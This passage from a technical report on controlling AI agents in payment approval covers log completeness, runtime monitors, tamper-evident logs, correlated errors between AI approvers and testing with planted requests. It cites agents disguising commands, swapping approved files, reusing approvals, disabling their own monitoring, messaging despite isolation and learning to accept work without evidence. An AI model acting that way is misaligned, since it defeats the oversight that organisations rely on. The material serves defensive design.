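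Object-centric logs avoid this by linking each event to every object it concerns, as *From Event Logs to Governed Action* (2026) explains. Each rule can then group the events in its own way. In *What Can Database Query Processing Do for Instance-Spanning Constraints?*, Aamer, Montali and Van den Bussche (2022) write a rule for finished logs as two database queries. The first returns the cases the rule applies to, and the second returns those that break it. The ban on self-approval could treat each invoice as a case, while the rule on totals could use each combination of supplier and 31-day period. For live logs, a database can update the results as each event arrives. Aamer and colleagues tested this on five rules about a printing business's orders and bills.

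Queries across cases can also reveal patterns that no single invoice shows. Rinderle-Ma and colleagues include a rule against a small group of users sharing the same two tasks in more than four cases. If agent-22 and agent-31 always approve each other's requests, every invoice could comply with the ban on self-approval, but the pair would break this rule, as would two honest colleagues in a small office who always approve each other's requests.

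### Reducing the routes to an effect

One way to make actions and effects match again is to give the agent narrow, typed tools instead of a command line. Each tool performs one business operation and accepts only certain kinds of arguments. For example, request_payment might take an invoice number and an amount. The tool's name in the log then shows what happened. But the agent can't handle tasks the designers didn't foresee, such as reading an invoice in an unusual file format. For such work, it could keep a command line in an isolated environment without network access or payment credentials. Even with narrow tools, an agent may be able to cause a payment without calling request_payment, for example by emailing a colleague to ask for it.

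A company can also check the rule at the resource, which here is the payment service or the bank. This covers payments the agent makes through a typed tool, a script or the nightly file, because all of these routes end at the same service. For payments, this is probably the most useful single measure. However, the service needs the approval history and the totals, and the measure fails if the company has an account at a second bank that doesn't check the rule. It is also less practical for effects without a single end point. For example, a confidential document can leave by email, chat or upload.

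### Deriving rules from hazards or instructions

Both measures require someone to know which effects matter. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes finding them with System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from aviation and other high-risk industries. Analysts list the people a system affects, what those people value and how they could lose it. They then identify behaviour that could cause each loss and write requirements to prevent it.

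The paper's example is a calendar agent that can list events, update events and send email. A user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a meeting with Bob. The agent moves the meeting and gives the reason in its email to Bob. Each tool works correctly, but combining them causes harm. The analysis leads to two rules: an email must not contain data that should be kept private from its recipient, and every attendee must get an email after an event is updated. Depending on the risk, the system would block an action, require it, allow it, or ask the user to confirm it.

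To apply the analysis to payments, analysts would start with money reaching the wrong account and work backwards to refunds, changes in the supplier database and split payments. They have to think of every route, which is hopeless if the agent can run any command. Doshi and colleagues therefore recommend agents with narrow tasks. They checked a formal model of the calendar system with the rules in force. They found no violations in runs up to a fixed length, and useful runs were still possible. They have not yet built the enforcement software or tested it on real tools.

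RefineAct instead derives rules automatically from each instruction. One language model turns the instruction into a formal goal, and another divides the goal into steps, with conditions that must hold before and after each. A logic program written in Prolog then checks every action the agent proposes. On 144 simulated tasks, this reduced the share with a safety failure from 77% to 39%. The reduction was smaller for finance tasks, from 74% to 47%. Across all tasks, average helpfulness rose from 1.0 to 1.9 on a 0-to-3 scale, and the method added about 20 seconds per task.

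Batole and colleagues acknowledge that the checker enforces the generated rules even if they don't match what the user wanted. In their example, the user asks the agent to send Alice $500 if the balance exceeds $1,000, but the rule only requires the balance to be known. A balance of $600 would satisfy it, though the user still has to confirm the transfer. After three failed attempts to correct an action, the agent may go ahead with its last proposal. RefineAct is therefore useful for reducing mistakes, but a ban on self-approval needs a fixed rule that no retry can bypass.

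### Proving that the software contains the model

Even with good rules, a bug in the software between the model and its tools could let a forbidden action through. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) addresses this by proving properties of that software while assuming nothing about the model. The verifier treats the model as a function that could return any action of the permitted types.

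The proof first shows that an abstract description of the software obeys the policy for every possible sequence of actions. It then shows that each step of a more detailed description matches a step of the abstract one in a way that preserves the policy. By induction, every run of the detailed description also obeys the policy.

Moon and Varshney applied this to PocketFlow, a very small framework for building agents with four types of action. They proved that the agent can read files only in its workspace, call only tools on an approved list and take only a limited number of steps. Checking each part of the program took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. Larger frameworks with dozens of action types remain untested.

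The guarantee still holds only if every external effect passes through the verified software, which is assumption 1 in another form. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend running the agent in a sandbox as well. They also warn that a general command tool "collapses the guarantee onto the primitive". If "shell" is on the approved list, the proof establishes only that the agent used an approved tool, regardless of what the command did.

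A proof can also succeed because its policy covers nothing. In one experiment, the language model that wrote the specification found no suitable field for the program's main effect and left the closest one empty. The safety condition was then true because the record was empty, and the specification passed all three quality checks. Hiding the program's code from the model while it wrote the policy avoided this problem. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that every safety condition applies to something that can happen. A company could test its payment rule similarly by sending one euro through every route it knows and confirming that each payment produces a release event.

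## Does the log match what was executed?

Even if every payment produces a release event, the log can be missing that event or contain events that never happened. Assumption 2 of the guarantee rules out both by requiring the log to be complete, correct and in order. This is hard to achieve with agents, because they often write part of their own log and many of them may write to it at the same time.

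### Lost and forged records

The effect of a lost record depends on how each rule uses it. Rule (a) forbids self-approval, rule (b) requires approvals from two principals other than the requester, and rule (c) requires every approval to be current.

Losing a record hides a violation if the check needs that record to detect it, and causes a false alarm if the check counts the record's absence as part of a violation. A forged record causes a false alarm in the first case and hides a violation in the second.

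| Record | Effect of losing a true one | Effect of adding a false one |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Hides a self-approval from rules (a) and (b) | False alarm, if it names an approver |
| Approval | False alarm under rule (b), but hides a self-approval from rule (a) | Hides a missing approver from rule (b) |
| Edit | Can hide an outdated approval from rule (c) | False alarm under rule (c) |
| Release | Hides any violation of rules (b) and (c) | False alarm, if two current approvals are missing |

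Losing the record of a self-approval does little harm, because rule (b) never counts the requester's approval and still requires two others. Losing the record of the request does more harm, because the checker then has no basis for excluding the requester and can count them as one of the two approvers.

A violation of rule (c) usually still shows when the log loses an edit. If agent-17 changes *v1* to *v2* and the log loses this edit, the approvals are still for *v1* and the release is for *v2*, so the log still violates the rule. The violation stays hidden only if the log loses every edit after the approval and the released content matches what the approver saw, for instance because agent-17 changed the account number and then changed it back.

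A record that names the wrong agent has the same effect as a missing record plus a forged one. If agent-17 approves its own request and the log attributes the approval to agent-31, the check for rule (a) misses the self-approval, and the check for rule (b) counts an approval that agent-31 never gave.

Wrong timestamps can also hide a violation. In the accounts department's log, agent-18 approved the payment at 10:03:15 and the payment service sent it at 10:03:16. If the approval system's clock was two seconds slow, the approval came after the payment was sent. Having the payment service number approvals and releases as it processes them is safer than having a checker compare times from two machines.

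### True, false or unknown

An ordinary checker treats a missing record as an event that did not happen. *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (2020) points out that the checker can then miss a violation or report one that never occurred. A more careful checker can also report "unknown".

*Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) presents a monitor of this kind for messages that arrive late or not at all. It uses Kleene's three-valued logic, in which "A and B" is false if either part is false, and "A or B" is true if either part is true, even if the other part is unknown. Otherwise, an unknown part generally makes the whole unknown.

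In each log below, agent-17 requests the payment in record 1, record 2 is missing, and the payment service releases the money at the end:

| Approvals after record 2 | Rule (a) | Rule (b) |
|---|---|---|
| agent-22 and agent-31 | Unknown, because record 2 may be a request by agent-22 | Unknown, for the same reason |
| agent-17 and agent-31 | Broken, whatever record 2 was | Unknown, because record 2 may be an approval by agent-22 |
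| None | Unknown, because record 2 may be an approval by agent-17 | Broken, because one record cannot contain two approvals |

(Kleene's logic alone would answer "unknown" in the last cell. It evaluates each possible approval separately and doesn't notice that a single record can supply only one of them.)

If record 2 arrives later, it may settle an unknown result but can't reverse a definite one. Basin and colleagues prove this for their logic, so an organisation can act on a definite answer without waiting for the rest of the log. Their prototype processed hundreds of events per second when messages arrived out of order.

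*Abducing Compliance of Incomplete Event Logs* (Chesani, De Masellis and colleagues, 2016) divides the favourable answers into strong and conditional compliance. For example, the payment might comply if record 2 was an approval by agent-22. An investigator would then know to look for that approval.

Sometimes a record exists but lacks a necessary field. *Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes the share of relevant actions that appear in a log from the amount of detail in each record. Its example is a database query logged without its arguments. An approval logged without the account number is enough to check rule (b) but not enough to check rule (c). Other facts may be impossible for a program to determine. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* gives the example of rules about what someone believed, which may need a human's judgement.

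All this assumes that the locations of the gaps are known. *What can we monitor over unreliable channels?* (Kauffman, Havelund and Fischmeister, 2021) considers monitoring when only the possible kinds of damage are known: lost, altered, repeated or out-of-order events. The paper calls a verdict *trustworthy* if, whenever the monitor reaches it on the damaged log, it would also reach it on the true log.

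Their definition gives different results for payment rules (a) and (b). If the log can lose events but not alter, add or reorder them, an alarm under rule (a) is trustworthy because the request and the later approval must both have happened, but an alarm under rule (b) is not, because the log may have lost an approval. The absence of an alarm is not trustworthy under either rule.

Kauffman and colleagues also prove that a verdict is trustworthy after any number of losses exactly when it is trustworthy after one. Keeping losses rare therefore doesn't guarantee a correct verdict, because if many lost events could make a verdict wrong, there is some log on which a single lost event is enough. *Runtime Verification of LTL on Lossy Traces* (Joshi, Tchamgoue and Fischmeister, 2017) gives an algorithm that determines whether a monitor can soundly check a given temporal formula despite such losses.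 *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) develops a logic for comparing the competing definitions in this field.

### When two logs disagree

A company may have several logs of the same payment, and they may conflict. The payment service's log might include an approval by agent-31 that the approval website's log lacks. A checker could answer "unknown" whenever this happens, or the company could decide beforehand which log to trust for each kind of fact.

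Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, recommend the second approach, and illustrate it with an invented law-firm-style case. A firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. Its written policy is more precise: before the agent emails an attachment to an outside address, a signed-in person must approve a permission that names the recipient and the exact file. The agent, the server that issues permissions and the mail gateway each keep a log. Three emails have different outcomes:

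| Evidence | Verdict on the email |
|---|---|
| All three logs agree, and the permission came before the email | It complied |
| The agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window, but the server's complete log contains no permission | It broke the policy |
| The agent's log names no permission, and the firm has lost the server's log for that hour | Undecidable |

The chat confirmation does not count because the policy requires a permission from the server. The missing permission proves a violation only because the server's log is complete for the relevant period. The same condition applies to an alarm under rule (b).

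One noncompliant email disproves the firm's claim about the whole month. To support the claim, the firm must show that every email complied and that the gateway's log includes all of them. For payments, proving that an agent broke the rule once is likewise much easier than proving that no agent ever did.

### Showing that nothing is missing

*Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) proves that a checker sometimes has to answer "unknown". The proof covers an adversary who can delay or suppress records but not forge them, and rules whose violations consist of events from at least two sources. Rule (a) is such a rule if requests come from the payment system and approvals from a separate website.

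If agent-22 requests a payment and later approves it, but someone suppresses the record of the request, the checker receives the same approval as it would if agent-22 had only approved the payment. It cannot distinguish the two cases. If it must answer by a deadline and may not answer "unknown", it has to give the same verdict in both, so it either misses the self-approval in the first case or raises a false alarm in the second.

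A monitor that blocks payments should therefore treat "unknown" as a refusal, at least until the missing record arrives. This delays some legitimate payments and lets anyone who can suppress records delay more of them, but a delay is easier to fix than a loss of money.

Sequence numbers reduce the number of unknown results. If each source numbers its records and record 8 arrives without record 7, record 7 must exist. Numbering alone can't detect the loss of the latest record, since no later number reveals the gap. So each source also sends a regular summary with its highest number so far and the time. If the summaries stop, the checker can't determine whether the source has failed or someone has silenced it, so it marks the source as unavailable after a set time.

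The checker should also limit its answer to the period that the summaries cover. If the summaries end at 10:03 and the checker answers at 10:05, it should report "no violation up to 10:03", because an action in the last two minutes may have broken a rule.

Kekatos and colleagues tested this on a team of four surveillance robots whose mission a language model had planned. There were nine violations of team-wide rules. Separate monitors on each robot wrongly reported no violation in all nine cases. A central monitor that ignored missing records did so in three, and their method in none. Leaving out the summaries saved only 24 of 364 bytes per robot in each reporting period, but led to 25 false all-clears in 72 checks.

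They also found that the source should assign the sequence numbers. If a collector numbers the records on arrival and then breaks down before forwarding them, its replacement starts a new sequence and the loss leaves no gap in the numbering. A source should also keep each record until the final checker has confirmed receipt. If it deletes the record when the collector confirms receipt, the only copy can be lost if the collector later breaks down.

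Agents that start and stop during a task make this harder, because new records stop appearing both when an agent finishes its work and when someone suppresses its records. In another test by Kekatos and colleagues, some robots left the team and others fell silent while still working. Treating every silent robot as having left produced 24 false all-clears, while treating them all as still present produced none but left unresolved 27 checks that a record of the departure would have settled. Recording arrivals and departures in the same numbered log removed both problems. A payment log should similarly number the events that start and stop agents.

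These methods assume that each source reports truthfully. An agent that never writes down its request can number everything else without a gap.

### Planner, gate, executor and auditor

One remedy is to take both the decisions and the log out of the agent's control. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, by Qishuai Jing, tests this with an agent that works on a computer's files and commands. The design has four roles:

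- The planner drafts an action.
- The policy gate allows it, refuses it or asks a human.
- The executor runs an approved action after checking the approval again.
- The auditor regularly reviews the shared log and reports anything unresolved.

The gate is an ordinary program with a file of 17 rules, so it makes the same decision about the same action regardless of which AI model proposed it. The agent can submit either a command or a structured description, which lists the type of operation, the full file path and the arguments so that the gate doesn't have to interpret the text of a command. The agent can't write to the gate, its rules or the log.

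Jing compared eight variants on 313 cases. There were 54 legitimate tasks, 74 openly dangerous actions, 122 dangerous actions in disguised form, 31 attempts to misuse or alter something after approval, and 32 faults such as a missing policy file. Of the disguised actions, 117 could actually run. The table shows how many of these got through in five of the variants:

| Variant | Actions that got through | Share |
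|---|---|---|
| No controls | 115 | 98.3% |
| Gate that checks the command's text | 51 | 43.6% |
| All four roles | 36 | 30.8% |
| The same, with a check of the file before it runs | 36 | 30.8% |
| The same, with an operating-system sandbox | 9 | 7.7% |

The sandbox limits which files a program can change, however someone phrases the command. It stopped 27 of the 106 actions that the final variant blocked, and it caught three quarters of the actions that got past everything else. The division into roles helped a lot, but by itself it would have let nearly a third of the disguised actions through.

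The 7.7% figure comes from a model of how the sandbox behaves, so Jing ran 94 of the disguised actions against the real sandbox, in a copy of the system. Of the 66 that could test the sandbox, 5 (7.6%) took effect, including one that deleted a file outside the permitted area. The close match is partly luck, because the model had not predicted that any of these five would take effect. Still, the real sandbox clearly helps. Of 88 actions that Jing ran both with and without it, 45 succeeded only without it, and none succeeded only with it.

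Jing also counted an action as executed if the gate asked for human approval, pessimistically assuming that the agent would answer the request itself. An independent approver who refused some of these requests would improve the results.

The final variant refused 6 of the 54 legitimate tasks, or 11.1%. The model had refused 11, but five of those only read files, which the real sandbox allows. The gate itself refused none of them, but the sandbox let the agent write to a smaller area than the gate did, so it blocked some tasks that the gate had approved. An organisation could avoid many of these refusals by giving both the same boundaries.

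Instructions to the AI model were a poor substitute. The three models permitted 78.1% of dangerous operations despite an instruction to require approval (again counting a request for confirmation as permission). They were also inconsistent, even at the setting meant to minimise random variation. The five answers to the same case agreed 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, depending on the model.

The study covers one computer and one operating system, and it leaves out collusion between agents. It therefore measures how well the roles contain one misbehaving agent, not whether two agents in different roles would check each other.

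### Approving exact bytes, and only once

Four faults in the software appeared only when Jing ran the tests. In one, the gate recorded a fingerprint of the agent's stated intention but not of the file that would run, so an agent could get approval for a harmless file, replace its contents and have the executor run the new version. The log would accurately show an approval followed by an execution, but the executed contents would not be the ones approved.

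The solution was to check the file's contents with a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file into a short string that almost certainly changes if even one byte of the file does. The gate stores this string with the approval, and the executor computes it again just before running the file. With this check, the system blocked 90.3% of the 31 cases of misuse after approval, up from 61.3%. In a separate test with real files, two of seven changes made after approval deleted a decoy file before the correction, and none of the seven ran after it.

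This makes rule (c) more exact, because the fingerprint can be the content *v* in the formula. For a payment, the fingerprint should cover the amount, the currency and the bank account that the payment service will use.

Another fault let an agent use an approval more than once. The system blocked 77.8% of attempts to reuse an approval, and 100% after Jing made each one valid for a single execution. The executor now records the use itself, because if a separate program recorded it afterwards and failed, the approval would remain valid.

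The three payment rules have the same gap. Suppose agent-22 and agent-31 approve the payment of 48,000 euros, and the payment service releases it twice. Each release has two earlier approvals of the right content with no edit in between, so the log passes even though the company has paid 96,000 euros. To prevent this, each release needs approvals that no earlier release has used.

If two programs check a single-use approval at the same moment, both may find it unused, so the system has to check the approval and mark it as used in one indivisible step. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a permission for one exact action that works this way. In each of 100 trials, 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same permission led to exactly one success. But Wu, Zhang and colleagues note that the scheme can't establish whether the evidence behind the permission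 was true, or whether the action could have happened without the permission.

### A log that lost up to a third of its records

In Jing's main tests, which ran one action at a time, the log contained every decision, execution and closing record. Then several programs wrote to it at once:

| Programs writing at once | Records lost |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% |
| 4 | 21.93% |
| 8 | 31.32% |

When programs write to the same file without coordination, they can overwrite or garble one another's records. Jing fixed this by using a lock to let only one program write at a time and making each program wait until its record was on the disk. The log then lost no records in five repetitions with one, two, four and eight programs, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. The test did not include attacks on the log.

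Such losses could easily undermine a separation-of-duty check. If the log loses records independently at the two-program rate, about 40% of payments with five events will be missing at least one record. At the eight-program rate, about 85% will. Many of these losses would cause false alarms, but a missing request or release could hide a violation without any sign that something was wrong.

The program that read the log made matters worse by skipping damaged lines without warning, so an auditor would have seen a shorter log that looked fine. Jing recommends a separate check that counts damaged lines. This check would not reveal records that had disappeared completely, but sequence numbers from each source would.

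The log also became slow to search as it grew. Finding a new approval among 50,000 records took about 164 milliseconds because the program read the whole log. Starting from the end cut this to under 1 millisecond, but finding the oldest record still took 228 milliseconds. A monitor that must find an old request before each approval therefore needs an index, or a long history will delay every payment.

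### What tamper-evident logs prove

A complete log is useful only if nobody changes it later. Many systems protect their logs with a *hash chain*, in which the fingerprint of each record also depends on the previous fingerprint. If *e*ᵢ is record *i* and *H* is the hash function, then

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ).

Changing record 2 changes *h*₂, which changes *h*₃ and every later fingerprint. Anyone who kept the original final fingerprint can detect the change by recomputing the chain.

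Someone outside the organisation has to keep that fingerprint. Otherwise, a person who controls the whole log can change record 2, recompute everything after it, and produce a valid chain. Cutting off the last few records also leaves a valid chain. An outside copy of the fingerprint reveals both kinds of change, but only for records written before the copy was made.

*Append-only storage* allows records to be added but not changed or deleted. This stops an agent from removing evidence, as long as the agent has no control over the storage itself.

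Neither measure shows that the log was complete or true when it was written. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a system that combines a hash chain with fingerprints on a public blockchain, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. It protects the records it receives but can't guarantee that it receives all of them. If agent-17 never logs its request, the chain has no gap that would reveal the omission. If agent-17 logs a false approval by agent-31, the chain only protects that record from later changes.

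A log writer outside the agent addresses part of this problem:

| Measure | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chain with an outside copy | No one has changed the records since the copy | That the records were true, or that none was missing |
| Append-only storage | No one without control of the storage has changed or deleted a record | The same |
| Numbers from each source | Which numbered records are missing | Events that the source never numbered |
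| Writer outside the agent | What the writer itself received or did | Events that never reached the writer |

If the payment service records each request, approval and release as it processes them, agent-17 can't leave out its request or invent an approval in the log. It would need agent-31's credential to submit a false approval. The log could still be wrong if the service has a bug or if an agent with access to the service alters the records at their source. The agent should also have no control over the monitor. In October 2026, OpenAI described agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, according to ABC News in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*.

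Zhao and colleagues recommend checking the log against an independent record in which every relevant action must appear, and checking that record against the log. For payments, the independent record could be the bank statement. A transfer without a release event means the log lost a record or the money left by an unrecorded route. A release event without a transfer means the payment failed or the record is false. The comparison can't confirm the approvals, because the bank statement doesn't contain them. To check those, the company needs the approval system's own log, with numbered records and a copy of the latest fingerprint kept outside the system.

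## Does a second approval add an independent judgement?

If all four assumptions of the guarantee hold, a clean result proves that two parties approved the payment of 48,000 euros. But the company requires a second approval so that someone catches what the first approver misses. If both approvers miss the same bad requests, the second approval adds only delay.

### How often do two reviewers miss the same request?

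Call a reviewer's *miss rate* the share of bad requests that the reviewer approves. If two reviewers have miss rates *e*₁ and *e*₂, and *r* is the correlation between their misses, then

P(both miss) = *e*₁*e*₂ + *r*√(*e*₁(1 − *e*₁)*e*₂(1 − *e*₂)).

This follows from scoring each reviewer 1 for a miss and 0 for a refusal. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both miss. Its average is the product of the two averages, *e*₁*e*₂, plus the covariance. The covariance is *r* times the product of the two standard deviations, and a score with average *e* has standard deviation √(*e*(1 − *e*)).

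If both reviewers miss 10% of bad requests, the formula gives:

| Correlation *r* | Both miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 54% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 36% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% |

Of 1,000 bad requests, one reviewer alone would let 100 through. An independent second reviewer would reduce this to 10, but one whose errors had a correlation of 0.6 with the first reviewer's would reduce it only to 64.

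Misses can be correlated even if the reviewers never communicate. Suppose one bad invoice in ten is a perfect forgery and the rest are easy to spot. Two careful reviewers who see only the invoice will both miss the forgeries and catch the rest, so *r* is 1.

### Language models make similar mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Pairs from the same company agreed more often, as did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies.

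This doesn't supply *r* directly. An approver can be wrong about a bad request only by approving it, so the relevant measure is how often two reviewers are wrong about the same request. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this for nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39.

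Kohli converts the average correlation, *r*, into an effective number of independent votes, *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), where *k* is the number of judges. Nine judges amount to about 2.2 independent votes, and at this correlation no number of judges could provide more than 2.6. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes barely helped. Many of the sentences are ambiguous, so some of the shared "errors" may be readings common to the models but not to most people. Such readings would still be a problem for a company that wants its approvers to apply the company's own reading of a policy.

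Newer and more accurate models still make correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs. The models were right about 92% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. This result is close to the second-to-last row of the table. With error rates of 8% and *r* = 0.56, the formula gives a joint error rate of 4.8%, compared with 0.64% for independent judges.

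The similarity between the requester and the approver matters too. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge the answers of 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). If agent-17 misreads an invoice and agent-22 runs on a similar model, agent-22 may well misread it the same way. Two approvers can therefore differ from each other and still both be too similar to agent-17 to check it well.

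None of these studies used payment requests, so a company can't take its *r* directly from them, but they do make *r* = 0 a bad default.

### People who approve by habit

A human approver has different weaknesses from a model, but may hardly be checking. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users of Claude Code, its coding agent, stop paying close attention after many permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. That figure alone is weak evidence that users aren't checking, since most of the requests are probably harmless and a careful user would approve nearly all of them too.

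A controlled test in the same article is much more informative. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic also ran the commands past its automated classifier, which can block an agent's actions. The published counts imply this table:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
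|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. The classifier alone let 116 through, and requiring both to approve would have reduced that to 110. The improvement is small mainly because a reviewer who misses 86% of bad requests can't add much to any other check. Even if the testers' misses had been independent of the classifier's, about 100 dangerous commands would still have got through.

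The testers also got worse during a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Developers working on their own projects might do better than these results suggest, because Anthropic sells the classifier as part of its product and the testers had none of their own files at risk. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful.

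### Reviewers that learn to approve

AI reviewers can also become less strict over time. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies pairs of agents that repeatedly solve tasks and check each other's work, in an environment designed by Shi, Zhang and Yang. The rule is that an agent may accept its partner's work only after receiving the partner's complete record of tool calls. In the main test, messages are too short to carry that record, so the rule requires both agents to reject every time.

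After each round, the agents learn whether their verdicts matched the true quality of the work. The partner's work is correct about 87% of the time, so an agent that follows the rule is usually told that it was wrong. In the first round, neither agent accepted without the record. But over ten rounds, both agents accepted without it in 65% of rounds with the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B, and in 82% in Shi, Zhang and Yang's runs with Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers call this collusion, but the agents don't need to agree on anything, because each can learn separately that accepting is usually marked correct.

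The incentive is easy to calculate. Let *p* be the probability that the work is correct. Without any evidence, accepting is right with probability *p* and rejecting with probability 1 − *p*, so accepting is better whenever *p* is above one half. Adding a penalty for accepting bad work helps only if the penalty is large enough. Suppose a right verdict earns 1 point, a wrong one costs 1 point, and accepting bad work costs a further λ. Accepting blindly still pays unless

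λ ≥ (4*p* − 2) / (1 − *p*).

The threshold is about 11 when *p* is 0.87, and 196 when *p* is 0.99. An accounts department where 99% of requests are good would create the same incentive if it graded human or AI approvers on how often their decisions turned out to be right.

Luo and colleagues instead trained the model with a reward that depends on evidence. An agent always loses a point for accepting work without the record, and loses nothing for rejecting work without it. This reduced joint acceptance without the record from 65% of rounds to 1%. The share of faulty work that the agents rejected, including in tests where the record could be sent, rose from 25% to 70%. Most of that improvement came from cases where the right answer was to reject everything. The training did much less to improve how well the agents judged the evidence. Where the record could be sent, the published figures imply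 that acceptances of faulty work fell only from about 9% of verdicts to 7.5%.

A log check could enforce the first of these. Write receive(*q*, *c*, *v*) for the event that the payment system delivers the complete documents for content *v* of case *c* to approver *q*. The rule is then:

ALWAYS ∀*q*, *c*, *v*: approve(*q*, *c*, *v*) → ONCE receive(*q*, *c*, *v*)

In the experiment, a monitor with this kind of rule would have blocked every acceptance that lacked the record. It can't detect whether the approver used the documents.

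Agents may also coordinate through channels that the approval log doesn't cover. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 OpenAI agents that found a way to exchange messages although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. They shared findings, divided up work and pursued common projects. One company controlled all of them, so a rule that compares controlling parties would have counted them as one party. Still, the incident shows that running agents in separate environments doesn't guarantee that they decide independently. If agent-22 and agent-31 can both write to a shared system, they may have influenced each other without leaving a trace in the payment log.

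### Why no log check can certify independence

Suppose agent-31 checks every request carefully, while agent-40 approves whatever arrives. In a month when all the requests are good, both approve everything and leave the same log. A checker that sees only the log must therefore pass both agents or fail both, even though only agent-31 checked the requests.

Response times don't solve this, because agent-40 could open every document and wait a minute before approving. A log can sometimes show that a reviewer is careless, for instance when a payment they approved turns out to be fraudulent, but it can't show that a reviewer who has seen only good requests would have refused a bad one.

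That claim compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Let *T* be the set of all runs that the system could produce. One version of the claim, for approver *q*, is:

A second approval adds an independent judgement only if the second approver can tell a bad request from a good one. For every possible log in which the second approver approves a good request, there must be another possible log that matches it up to the approver's decision, except that the request is bad, and in which the approver refuses it.

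This is a hyperproperty, like the confidentiality conditions in the hiring example. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) introduced the term for policies that trace properties cannot express. If every run in a set satisfies a trace property, so does every run in any subset. The condition above differs because a system with the two runs *t* and *t*′ satisfies it, but a system with only *t* does not, even though *t* is unchanged.

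The simpler rule "*q* never approves a bad request" is a trace property if the log marks which requests are bad. But a log with no bad requests satisfies it automatically, as an empty log satisfies the two-approver rule. The correlation *r* is no easier to estimate from one run, because it depends on how two reviewers respond to many bad requests.

*Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014) presents HyperLTL, a logic that can express such conditions because it can refer to several runs at once, whereas standard temporal logics refer to one at a time. The difficulty is obtaining *T*. For a small program, a model checker can work it out from the code. Nobody has a comparable description of how a language model or a tired supervisor will respond to every possible invoice, so a company has to produce some of the missing runs itself.

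### Planting bad requests

The most direct method is to send reviewers requests that the company knows are bad, as in the test of permission requests. If a reviewer's miss rate is *m* and the trials are independent, the probability of refusing all *n* planted requests is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *m* gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n* on the miss rate of a reviewer who refuses them all. For 100 planted requests, the bound is about 3%, the same as for the earlier tool that made no errors in 100 trials.

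Multiplying the two reviewers' bounds to get a joint miss rate of at most 0.09% assumes that their misses are independent, which the company doesn't know. It is better to send the same planted requests to both reviewers and count how many get past both. If none of 100 does, the joint miss rate is at most about 3%, whatever the correlation. To show that it is below 1%, the company needs about 300 planted requests with no joint miss.

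The timing of the test also matters. The agents in *PROVE* followed the rule at first and began accepting together between the second and sixth rounds, so a test in the first round would have missed this. The human testers also performed best early in the session. Planted requests should therefore arrive throughout a reviewer's normal work, and the company should restart the count after it changes the model or its instructions.

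The bound applies only to bad requests like the planted ones. Tests with a hundred invoices whose totals are obviously wrong do little to show how often both reviewers would miss a forged invoice with a plausible bank account. The reviewers must also be unable to recognise the tests, and the payment service must block payment of a planted request even if both reviewers approve it. Despite these limits, planting requests is the only method discussed here that measures the joint miss rate; the others are only meant to reduce it.

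### Choosing approvers at random

Under Clark and Wilson's random selection, if a payment needs one approver and agent-17's owner has one accomplice among the 20 who are eligible, the accomplice is chosen 5% of the time. If the payment needs two approvers and two of the 20 are accomplices, the chance that both are chosen is 1 in 190.

These odds hold for a single attempt. If the owner can resubmit a refused request without consequences, and one approval is enough, the chance of reaching the accomplice is above one half after 14 attempts. A refused request should therefore stay with the same approver or go to an investigator. A system that the requester can't influence should also choose the approver, and only after the request is final.

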